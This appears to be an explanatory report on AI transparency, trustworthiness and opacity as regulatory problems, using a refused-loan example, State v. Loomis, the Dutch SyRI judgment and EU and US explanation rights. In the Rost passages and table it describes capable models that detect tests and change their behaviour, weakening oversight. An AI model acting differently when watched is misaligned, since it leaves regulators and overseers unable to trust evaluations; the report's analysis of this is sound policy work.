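# Transparency and Trustworthiness of AI Decisions as a Regulatory Problem

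## What do transparency, trustworthiness and system limits mean?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Governments that regulate these systems mostly ask that they be transparent and trustworthy. Both are everyday words that lawmakers, engineers and political scientists each define in their own way. Before a regulator can enforce a rule that uses them, someone must decide who should be able to find out what about the system, and what the system should be fit to do.

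### A refused loan

A woman applies for a loan at a bank that bought its scoring model from a software company. A clerk enters her details, and the model returns a number representing the chance that she will default. The number is above the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses her the loan. The clerk cannot tell her why, because the model gives him only the number.

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the definitions in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Under these definitions, the software company is the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the bank is the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority. The applicant and the regulator are also involved, and the four parties need to know quite different things. The applicant needs to know which facts counted against her, whether they are correct,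 and what she could change or dispute. The bank needs to know whether the model works on customers like its own, and when staff should overrule it. The provider knows the training data and the test results but may know little about the bank's customers or where the bank sets its cut-off. The regulator has less use for a single case and needs to know how often the model is wrong across all applicants, which applicants the errors affect, and how many other banks rely on the same product.

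Aula and Erkkilä (2024) note in *AI and transparency* that developers, users, regulators and the wider public need different things from transparency. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add commercial rivals to this list, who could use what they learn to copy a model or build a better one.

Bought-in models are common. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, published a survey of 196 firms. Outside suppliers accounted for 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they classed as highly material, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances of safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing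 the Financial Times. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they were reporting on themselves, but the clerk who has only a number to go on is probably in a common position.

### Written rules, learned models and agents

A bank's software can apply a rule that a person wrote, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. An applicant or a judge could read that rule. A learned model is built from examples instead. The provider collects records of past loans, each with the facts known at the time and the eventual outcome, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, until its scores match the outcomes as closely as it can make them. The provider's engineers choose the data, the target and the procedure, but nobody chooses the rule that results. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) describes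 the change from written rules to learned ones as a move from "top down" to "bottom up" programming.

How far a person can read the result depends on its size. In a simple learned model, the score is a weighted sum of the facts,

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

where each *x* is a fact such as income or the number of missed payments, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) then turns the sum into a probability of default. With ten facts there are ten weights, and anyone with some statistics can see that each missed payment pushes the probability up by so much. A large neural network passes the facts through layer after layer of such sums, with a non-linear step between layers, so that the effect of income comes to depend on everything else in the application at once. Its weights are just as definite as the ten in the small model.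 They no longer add up to anything a person could state as a rule.

A scoring model of either size does one job, which is to turn a fixed list of facts into one number. The bank can later check that number against whether the borrower repays or defaults, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A *general-purpose model* learns from very large amounts of text or other data, mostly by predicting parts of the data from the rest, and can then perform a wide range of tasks that its provider need not have listed in advance. The AI Act distinguishes such a model from an AI system. The European Commission explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

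If those components include tools, the model can work as an *agent*, which takes in information from its surroundings and acts in ways that may affect those surroundings. An agent at the bank might read the applicant's statements, query the scoring model, and write and send the refusal. Few firms use agents this way. DIGIT reported that 80% of the firms that fully completed the British survey had deployed agents of some kind, but 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

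Cofone and Strandburg apply one framework to predictive, generative and agentic AI because, they argue, a company can hide its own choices behind any of them. That argument holds for secrecy but less well for testing. A regulator can ask how often a credit score is wrong, but no single error rate can describe a model that might be given any task.

### Where opacity comes from

*Opacity* means that people who need to judge a system's decisions cannot find out or understand how it reached them. It matters to regulators because it can hide errors and discrimination. Most of the literature follows a 2016 article by the researcher Jenna Burrell, which distinguishes three causes: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of learned models. A person affected by a decision may well face all three at once.

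Secrecy comes first because it is a choice. The provider does not want rivals to copy its model, and the bank fears that applicants would manipulate the criteria if they knew them. Philosophical Disquisitions considers secrecy in many ways the easiest kind to address, since people created it and can end it, if necessary by appointing auditors to examine the system on the public's behalf. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), however, argues that secrecy can be hard to solve and that solving it is sometimes undesirable. The two views are closer than they look, because a legislature knows how to write a disclosure law but there are strong interests against it.

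Cofone and Strandburg doubt that the two usual excuses for secrecy, trade secrets and the risk of gaming, deserve much deference, because a company can use them to cover choices that serve only itself. They define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that gets someone a result she does not merit. An applicant who learns that card debt counts against her and pays it off is not gaming the system, because she has become a better risk.

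Even if the provider published everything, the applicant would have code and weights that she cannot read. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) recommends addressing this lack of skill with better education in computing and independent experts to advise the people affected. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the system, so the same model can be clear to the provider's statistician and opaque to the clerk. Training does not remove the problem entirely, because someone who understands every part of a model may still find that it has too many connections to work through.

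That overlaps with complexity itself, which remains a barrier even when the reader has full access and full training. Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), traced it to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Lepri and colleagues want developers to use models that people can interpret, though they accept that these may be less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* instead proposes equipping systems to explain themselves. In *AI's “Black Box” Problem*, the legal scholar Chesterman divides the subject in much the same way but is more pessimistic. Courts can order a company to open a proprietary system, and experts can work out one that is merely complicated. Where the opacity comes from the learning itself, he sees a choice between finding new kinds of explanation, accepting that some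 machine decisions have no explanation, and refusing to let machines make the decision.

Opacity that is blamed on a model's complexity may partly be due to secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg think technical opacity is "often overstated", because a company can disclose a great deal about even the most inscrutable model, including the character of its training data and its pattern of errors. This is right for regulators, but such disclosure is less useful to an applicant, who cannot learn from a model's overall record why it scored her as it did.

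Burrell's scheme does not cover a further difficulty with the most capable general-purpose models. Recent ones can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that full access to their weights and training logs does not resolve this. He contrasts them with COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model and its opacity comes from trade secrecy, so forced disclosure would largely remove it. Rost alone rated the six oversight arrangements he compares, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis, but the contrast between these two cases does not depend on the ratings.

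### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

Writers on AI often use *transparency*, *explanation* and *interpretability* interchangeably. Transparency means that information about a system is available to a particular audience in a form that audience can use. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can examine the model itself and follow how it turns inputs into outputs.

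Each can occur without the others. COMPAS is interpretable in principle but not transparent, because of trade secrecy. A provider that publishes the weights, training data and test results of a huge neural network is very open, but nobody can follow how the model works. The bank could send the applicant an explanation ("too many recent credit applications") while both companies disclose nothing else, but then she could not check whether it was true.

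Official usage is less consistent. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), now under revision, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how it made a decision, and interpretability for why it made that decision and what the output means for the user. NIST's interpretability is therefore close to what most people would call an explanation. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines transparency as people without technical training being able to understand a system's inner mechanisms, a standard that hardly any large model could meet. The AI Act uses the term more broadly in Recital 27, quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, to include being able to trace and explain what a system does, telling people that they are dealing with a machine, informing deployers of the system's "capabilities and limitations",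 and informing affected persons of their rights. A company could do well on some of these and badly on others, so a duty simply to "be transparent" doesn't specify what it must do or for whom.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is people's willingness to rely on something. *Trustworthiness* is the quality of deserving that reliance for a stated purpose. Aula and Erkkilä warn that people can trust actors who are fundamentally untrustworthy. They also describe an experiment in which explanations increased citizens' trust in government algorithms more than access to the algorithm did. That result describes citizens' attitudes and would be the same if the decisions were poor. The finding that 81% of British firms rely on suppliers' assurances also measures trust. Judging whether the systems deserve that trust requires examining the systems themselves.

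Aula and Erkkilä point out that a policy aimed at trust also has a different goal from one aimed at accountability, because it succeeds when more people accept and use AI.

According to NIST, a trustworthy AI system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability are the base, since openness does not make up for a credit score that fails to predict repayment. The European Commission's expert group on AI also made transparency one of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) links the group's terms so that trustworthiness depends on transparency, transparency works through explanations, and explanations give people what they need to contest a decision. This is an aspiration, because people cannot effectively contest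 a loan refusal if the explanation is wrong or if no one at the bank will reconsider the decision. NIST also cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

Trustworthiness depends on the stated purpose. A model that is trustworthy for small consumer loans may not be for mortgages. The AI Act similarly defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its *intended purpose*, which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider has specified.

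### Three senses of "limits"

People who ask about an AI system's limits may want to know its error rate, the conditions under which that rate no longer holds, or the most the system can do.

An error rate means little unless the conditions of measurement are known. NIST therefore wants developers to pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the expected use. It also matters which errors the figure counts. Suppose the provider tests its model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,000 defaulted, and that at the bank's cut-off the model would have refused 700 of the defaulters and 900 of the 9,000 who repaid. It is wrong about those 900 and about the 300 defaulters it would have accepted, which gives an error rate of 12%. But of the 1,600 people it would have refused, 900, or 56%, were good customers. An applicant has more reason to care about the second figure, though the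 bank may be content with the first.

Both figures hold for borrowers like those in the test, in similar economic conditions. Lepri and colleagues note that conventional scoring, which relies on financial history, works badly for people without one, such as new immigrants and recent graduates. A recession or a new kind of loan could make the figures inaccurate for everybody. In 2020 NIST proposed a principle for this problem, which *Can AI Explain Itself?* summarises under the name "knowledge limits". Under this principle, a system should operate only under the conditions its designers built it for, or when it has enough confidence in its output, and should otherwise give no decision. The principle is difficult to apply because someone has to know where those conditions end, and a model can return a confident score for an applicant unlike anyone in its training data.

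A system's limits can mean the upper bound of what it can do. This is hardly an issue for the scoring model, which can only return a number, but it may be the most important limit for a general-purpose model, because the danger can lie in what the model does well. The AI Act comes closest to this sense with the term *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares a model with other models and sets no ceiling. It also depends on recorded capabilities, so it misses any that testers have not looked for.

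A regulator needs all of this information because each part supports a different decision. With the error rate alone, the bank's supervisor can approve the scoring model this year but has no grounds for suspending it when unemployment doubles. If the supervisor knows only the conditions of use, it cannot tell whether the model was good enough within them. The supervisor also needs to know what else a model can do, because an agent might handle loan paperwork almost without error, under the conditions its provider specified, while the model inside it could also gain access to the bank's payment system. Each part also requires different evidence. A sample of past cases yields an error rate, and a deliberate search for unusual cases can find where the model fails. Tests of the model's maximum capabilities can show that it is able to do something, but a failed attempt shows only that it did not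 do it that time.

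## Why does an opaque decision make oversight harder?

A banking supervisor who doubts the loan refusal needs someone to answer for it. Rost compares oversight arrangements using the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which sets three conditions. Overseers must be able to observe what the decision-maker did (*information*). A competent body must be able to make the decision-maker justify it (*debate*). That body must also be able to impose consequences if the justification is poor (*judgment*).

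Opacity makes oversight harder because people cannot properly debate or judge a decision without knowing its grounds. At the bank, the clerk can only point to the number. His managers can say that it was above their cut-off, but that restates the refusal without justifying it. The provider can describe how it trained the model, but its engineers did not choose the rule that the model applies. Even if they all answer honestly, the supervisor still doesn't know whether the refusal was sound.

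Imposing consequences depends mostly on legal power, and Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal workings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can recall a medical device that uses AI. Opacity leaves that power intact but makes it hard to know when to use it, so the regulator has to rely on records of outcomes, which take time to build up.

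### What opacity can hide

Chesterman (2020) argues in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that opacity can let inferior decisions pass, conceal impermissible ones, and make some decisions illegitimate even when the outcome is right.

The claim about inferior decisions assumes that people decide better when others can check their work. Chesterman's most striking examples involve deceit. Volkswagen wrote code that made its cars' emissions look lower in regulators' tests than in normal use, and Uber built a version of its app that picked out users who seemed to be working for regulators. In both cases people knew how the software worked and hid it, so the examples offer evidence about secrecy but little about learned models. With those models, the more ordinary danger is that nobody examines poor data and staff defer to the result. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence,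 and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that staff may "rubber stamp" a computer's recommendation because they lack the time or skill to question it, or because following it reduces their own responsibility. Similarly, Chesterman cites a survey in which Canadian lawyers and judges did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable, but liked them partly because using one made it less likely that anyone would blame them.

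Still, an opaque system does not necessarily make worse decisions than the alternative. Chesterman reports one argument for statistical risk assessment, that it has repeatedly outperformed professional judgment. Rost, however, cites a study in which COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending, did only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Researchers can settle this kind of dispute by comparing predictions with outcomes, without seeing the formula.

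Opacity makes impermissible decisions harder to detect. A bank is not allowed to refuse people because of their ethnic origin, even if doing so would improve its predictions, but a model can learn such a pattern without anyone intending it. Amazon trained a model on ten years of data to screen job applications, and shut it down when programmers discovered that it rated women's applications lower than men's. The programmers could discover this because they had the model, but a rejected applicant sees only one refusal, which looks the same whatever the reason for it. Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that opacity makes it difficult for people to judge whether they have suffered discrimination.

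A model is in one respect easier to investigate than a person. Investigators can rerun it with one detail changed and see whether the result changes, whereas an employer who prefers men is unlikely to admit it. But Chesterman points out that someone has to give investigators access to the model. Without access, they can find a disparity in outcome records but not its cause. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was right in nearly two-thirds of cases, but that among people who did not reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as whites to have been labelled high risk. Critics accused ProPublica of oversimplifying risk assessment and selecting its results, and the developer disputed the analysis. Access to the formula would have let both sides argue about how the disparity arose, though it would not have settled what counts as fair.

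Chesterman argues that an opaque decision can be illegitimate even when it is correct. Some decisions have authority because the decision-maker gives public reasons that others can test, and a court that cannot give reasons has failed at its job even if the sentence is appropriate. Juries are an awkward exception because they don't explain their verdicts. Chesterman replies that a judge guides the jury and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. He applies the argument mainly to courts and public authorities, so it has less force against a bank, which has never had to justify itself to the public as a judge does.

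The philosopher Seth Lazar would extend the duty to explain decisions to private companies. In Abiri's restatement of his argument (*Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, 2026), automated systems already help determine what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. Lazar counts this as governing, and holds that those who govern owe the governed enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the power is legitimate. The most doubtful step is treating influence as governing. A single bank that refuses a loan hardly governs the applicant, who can try another. But if most banks in the country buy the same scoring model, she can't easily avoid its score by changing banks, and it becomes more reasonable to say that she is governed.

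Abiri's own argument is about legitimacy as a belief, which exists when people accept that power is exercised rightfully. He thinks that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who cannot learn the reasons. That gives governments a reason to worry about opacity, but people can also accept a bad system because its explanations sound good. Lazar's version avoids this problem because it depends on whether the reasons are good enough, whatever the public thinks of them.

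### *State v. Loomis*

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a court may use a secret formula in sentencing. Police had arrested Loomis in 2013 after a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecution asked the sentencing judge to use them anyway, and he cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. For the two charges, he sentenced Loomis to a total of eleven years, six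 of them in confinement.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it calculated the scores or weighed the factors. Loomis and the judge saw the same pages, which showed his scores as bars on a scale of one to ten and listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his earlier arrests. An expert witness for the defense testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

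Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Earlier rulings had held that a court may not rely on a report the defendant has had no chance to deny or explain. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that Loomis could check the 21 answers and dispute the scores, and that the trial judge had seen nothing he had not. Chesterman notes that this was true because the judge did not know how COMPAS had produced the scores either. Their equal ignorance may have been fair between them, but it meant that if Northpointe had weighted a factor badly, no one in the courtroom could have found the mistake.

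Studies of COMPAS's accuracy conflicted, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin said it was not in a position to evaluate them. Officials in New York had found the tool satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same service judged it reliable, although its scale for violent crime fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin had not finished a study of its own population.

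The court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. They also may not treat the scores as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that its developer did not design it for sentencing. These rules did not help Loomis, because the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted that he had given it "little or no weight".

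The warnings honestly tell a judge that the score may be wrong, but not how wrong, in which direction, or for whom. She can ignore the score or guess how much to discount it. Permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate, because a judge who decides that an offender is too dangerous for probation has in practice decided to imprison him. Chesterman records that the chief justice tried to clarify the distinction in a separate opinion, writing that courts may consider such tools but must not rely on them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and Loomis left prison in August 2019.

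### Proving intent and cause

Loomis had also objected that COMPAS used gender. Because the formula was a trade secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis argued that it treated gender as a cause of crime. The state replied that it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had also failed to prove that the trial judge relied on gender.

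The lawyer Yavar Bathaee described a general form of this difficulty in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Under many legal rules, liability depends on what someone intended or on whether the harm was a foreseeable result of their actions. A learned model has no intentions in the sense these rules require, and the people who built it may be unable to predict its decisions or reconstruct them afterwards. A victim therefore cannot prove the required intent or foreseeability, and may go without a remedy even when the harm is clear.

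Opacity causes the most difficulty for rules about intent. Suppose the bank's model disadvantages an ethnic minority because it has learned to give lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes. Nobody at the bank intended that, so an applicant who has to prove a discriminatory purpose will lose. But US civil rights law also recognises *disparate impact*, which concerns the effects of a practice on a group, and she could show that with statistics. Causation is easier to prove than intent but harder than disparate impact. An expert who can rerun the model with a different postcode can test whether the postcode made the difference, though this again requires access. Bathaee thought that the ordinary tests still work when a model only assists a human decision, but that helps little if the clerk follows the model's score every time.

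### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. From 2014, legislation let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education. An agency replaced the names with codes and checked the data against a *risk model*, a set of predetermined indicators of possible fraud. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged, and government analysts decided who deserved investigation. The resulting risk report could stay in a register for two years, and no law required officials to tell the person. Some projects examined particular neighbourhoods, including parts of Rotterdam and Haarlem.

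Several civil society groups and two individuals, later joined by a trade union federation, sued the Dutch government over SyRI, its fraud-detection system. The government withheld the risk model, the indicators and the data used in particular projects, because citizens who knew them might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The claimants described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning, a method based on large neural networks. The government said that it compared existing records using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not assess the government's description, because the government had given it neither the model nor any other objectively verifiable information. The court was willing to assume that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

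The court agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology to do it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows interference with private life only where it is necessary and proportionate. The court held that the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to strike a fair balance, and declared that its central provisions had no binding effect. Human Rights Watch (2020) commented that people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them without knowing how the model worked. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

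Neither the Wisconsin court nor the Dutch one learned how the system before it worked, yet they reached opposite results, probably in large part because the burden of justification fell on different sides. Loomis had to show that something was wrong with his sentence, which he could not do because the system's workings were a trade secret. In The Hague, both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the government had to justify the interference, and its secrecy weakened its case. The Dutch claimants were also challenging the legislation as a whole and did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, and the judgment contains no finding about how often it did.

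### Are people any less opaque?

During Loomis's appeal, the state's lawyer said that nobody knows what goes on in a judge's head, and that "it's a black box, too". John Zerilli and colleagues developed this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). Human decision-makers cannot report the workings of their own brains, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that moved them. Yet the law accepts ordinary reasons from them, such as "he has broken his probation before". Demanding a full account of a machine's inner workings therefore applies a double standard.

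Critics who say that transparency rules hold AI to a higher standard than people are right about the most ambitious demands, because no bank has ever had to give a neurological account of its loan officers' decisions. But the comparison with people is a weaker excuse for a system that gives no reasons at all. A judge has to state grounds that an appeal court can check against the evidence and the law. This check is useful even if the judge had other motives, because a sentence can be reversed if the stated grounds do not support it. COMPAS gave Loomis a score without stating any such grounds. A flaw in a widely sold model also reaches more people than one loan officer's prejudice, because it affects applicants at every bank that uses the model.

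Another defence of opaque systems comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that careful proof of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Chesterman accepts this for medicine, where clinical trials measure whether a treatment helps and patients can weigh the risks for themselves. Of the AI arrangements he studied, Rost rates the FDA's oversight of AI devices strongest on accountability, largely because manufacturers must show evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them. He finds the FDA's monitoring weaker once a device is in use.

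The medical argument depends on an outcome that everyone agrees to measure. Lenders can measure this only in part, since they see whether borrowers repay but not whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Sentencing has no agreed outcome to measure. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin observed that sentences also serve to punish and deter, so a tool could predict reoffending perfectly and still not show what sentence someone deserved.

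In a 2017 article that Abiri summarises, the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr set out conditions under which public agencies could use machine learning and still meet their existing duties to give reasons and submit to review. Chesterman also sees promise in ordinary administrative law. He argues that an official who may not delegate a decision to another person should not be able to delegate it to a machine, and that a court can overturn a decision if the official cannot show that she considered the relevant facts. He cautions, however, that people have to know enough to bring a challenge, and opacity may keep them from suspecting that anything is wrong. The SyRI case shows that existing law can be enough when organised claimants challenge a whole scheme. Loomis brought his challenge alone, with only his scores to argue from, and the result was a required warning in future defendants'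 cases.

### Where disclosure may stop helping

In most of these disputes, access to the system would have helped. Rost's contrast between COMPAS and models that detect when they are being tested is part of a wider claim that disclosure helps less as systems surpass the people who oversee them. He rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, the power to correct the system, protection from arbitrary power, whether authority is held at the right level, and resilience. The table lists the form of opacity he associates with each arrangement and the number of criteria on which he rates it strained or failing.

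| Arrangement | Main source of opacity | Would disclosure cure it? | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US state courts | Trade secrecy | Yes | 3 |
| FDA regulation of AI medical devices | Too many devices to review fully | Partly | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn legal principles into technical rules | Partly | 3 |
| Nuclear safeguards, as a model for AI | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not AI capabilities | No | 2 |
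| UK AI Security Institute | Models detect tests and adapt to them | No | 4 |
| Voluntary commitments by leading AI companies | Companies set, run and interpret their own checks | No | 6 |

Rost made all 36 ratings himself and names three that another analyst might reasonably change. He also acknowledges that the whole comparison is confounded, because the most capable systems happen to have the newest and weakest oversight. The FDA has been regulating since 1906 and can order recalls, while the companies' commitments date from 2023 and are not binding. Ranking the arrangements by how mature their institutions are would fit the results about as well as ranking them by how capable the systems are. He treats nuclear safeguards only as an analogy, and when he also removes the voluntary commitments, the remaining four counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4. He says four cases like these could not support even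 a hypothesis that strain grows with capability.

Rost's claim about disclosure is more persuasive than the counts, but it combines two different problems. The first is that where companies check themselves, no outside body has the power to demand answers. A legislature could create one however capable the models are. The second is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, which no institutional change would fix. Rost suspects that this ability to respond matters more than capability itself. He predicts that disclosure would still work for a very powerful climate model, which does not react to its overseers, and would fail for a less capable system that does. If he is right, disclosure would still work for the bank's scoring model, which returns the same score whether or not a regulator is watching, but it might not work for an agent that the bank builds on a general-purpose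 model.

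## What must the law require to be disclosed, and to whom?

Even where disclosure would work, as with a credit-scoring model, a legislature has to decide which company must disclose what, and to whom. No single law settles this for a refused loan. In the EU, data protection law gives the applicant a right to an explanation, while the AI Act requires the model's provider to inform the bank and keep records for regulators. In the United States, federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and some states are adding duties of their own.

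### What the applicant can learn in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, places most of its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

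In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed much of the gap that might let a bank avoid both articles by placing a clerk between the score and the refusal. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU (2023) recognised that she might then be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would owe her none if it had decided nothing, and the lender generally would not have the information. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU therefore held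 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", so it may or may not cover a bank whose clerks overrule one score in five. The bank in the loan example also differs from SCHUFA's customers because it calculates the score itself, with software it bought. The court's reasoning probably still applies, since a clerk who follows nearly every score adds little to the decision. But the bank would then have to give the applicant an explanation that perhaps only the software's provider knows how to write.

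The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment concerned what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although its assessment had found that she could not afford the contract. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she needed at least her own data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list other scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

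The CJEU confirmed that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

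That suggestion leaves a company plenty of choice about what to disclose. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is 10% or more. The applicant's weighted sum in a simple scoring model is *z* = −1.6, which gives a probability of about 17%. Each missed payment adds 0.4 to *z*, and each €1,000 of card debt adds 0.1. With two fewer missed payments, *z* would be −2.4 and the probability about 8%. With €6,000 less card debt, *z* would be −2.2 and the probability just under 10%. The bank could truthfully tell her either. She can still pay off the debt, but if one of the missed payments is a clerical error, she needs to know that missed payments affected the decision. The judgment does not settle which statement the bank must give her, or whether one is enough.

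It also gives her little means of checking the explanation. The CJEU pointed out that she can obtain her personal data and see whether they are correct. In practice, a regulator or court would have to investigate whether the company used them as it described.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right. It applies to most of the *high-risk systems* listed in the Act's Annex III, whose uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, bring the strictest duties short of a ban. If a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right would apply even at a bank whose clerks actually weigh the score against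 other evidence. "Main elements" might mean the score and the cut-off, or only a phrase such as "insufficient income".

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may therefore leave it with little practical effect. That seems right for a bank whose clerks always follow the score, but if they use their judgment, Article 86 may give the applicant the only right to an explanation. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents national consumer groups, wants official guidelines on what deployers must say. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that a company which thinks it owes no explanation must give its reasons within a short, fixed time.

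### Refusal notices in the United States

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit has a right to reasons, however much of the decision was automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she failed to reach the lender's qualifying score. But the reasons can be very brief. The regulation's official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against her.

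The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in 2022 that a lender cannot avoid this duty because its model is too complex. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on that guidance. The CFPB has since loosened other fair lending rules, and Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that it is withdrawing a 2020 advisory as a result. That advisory concerned special credit programmes for underserved communities, not refusal notices.

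Other regulators have been more active. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article adds that an applicant's rights after a refusal depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that state banking regulators have described how their examiners may assess AI, including generative AI.

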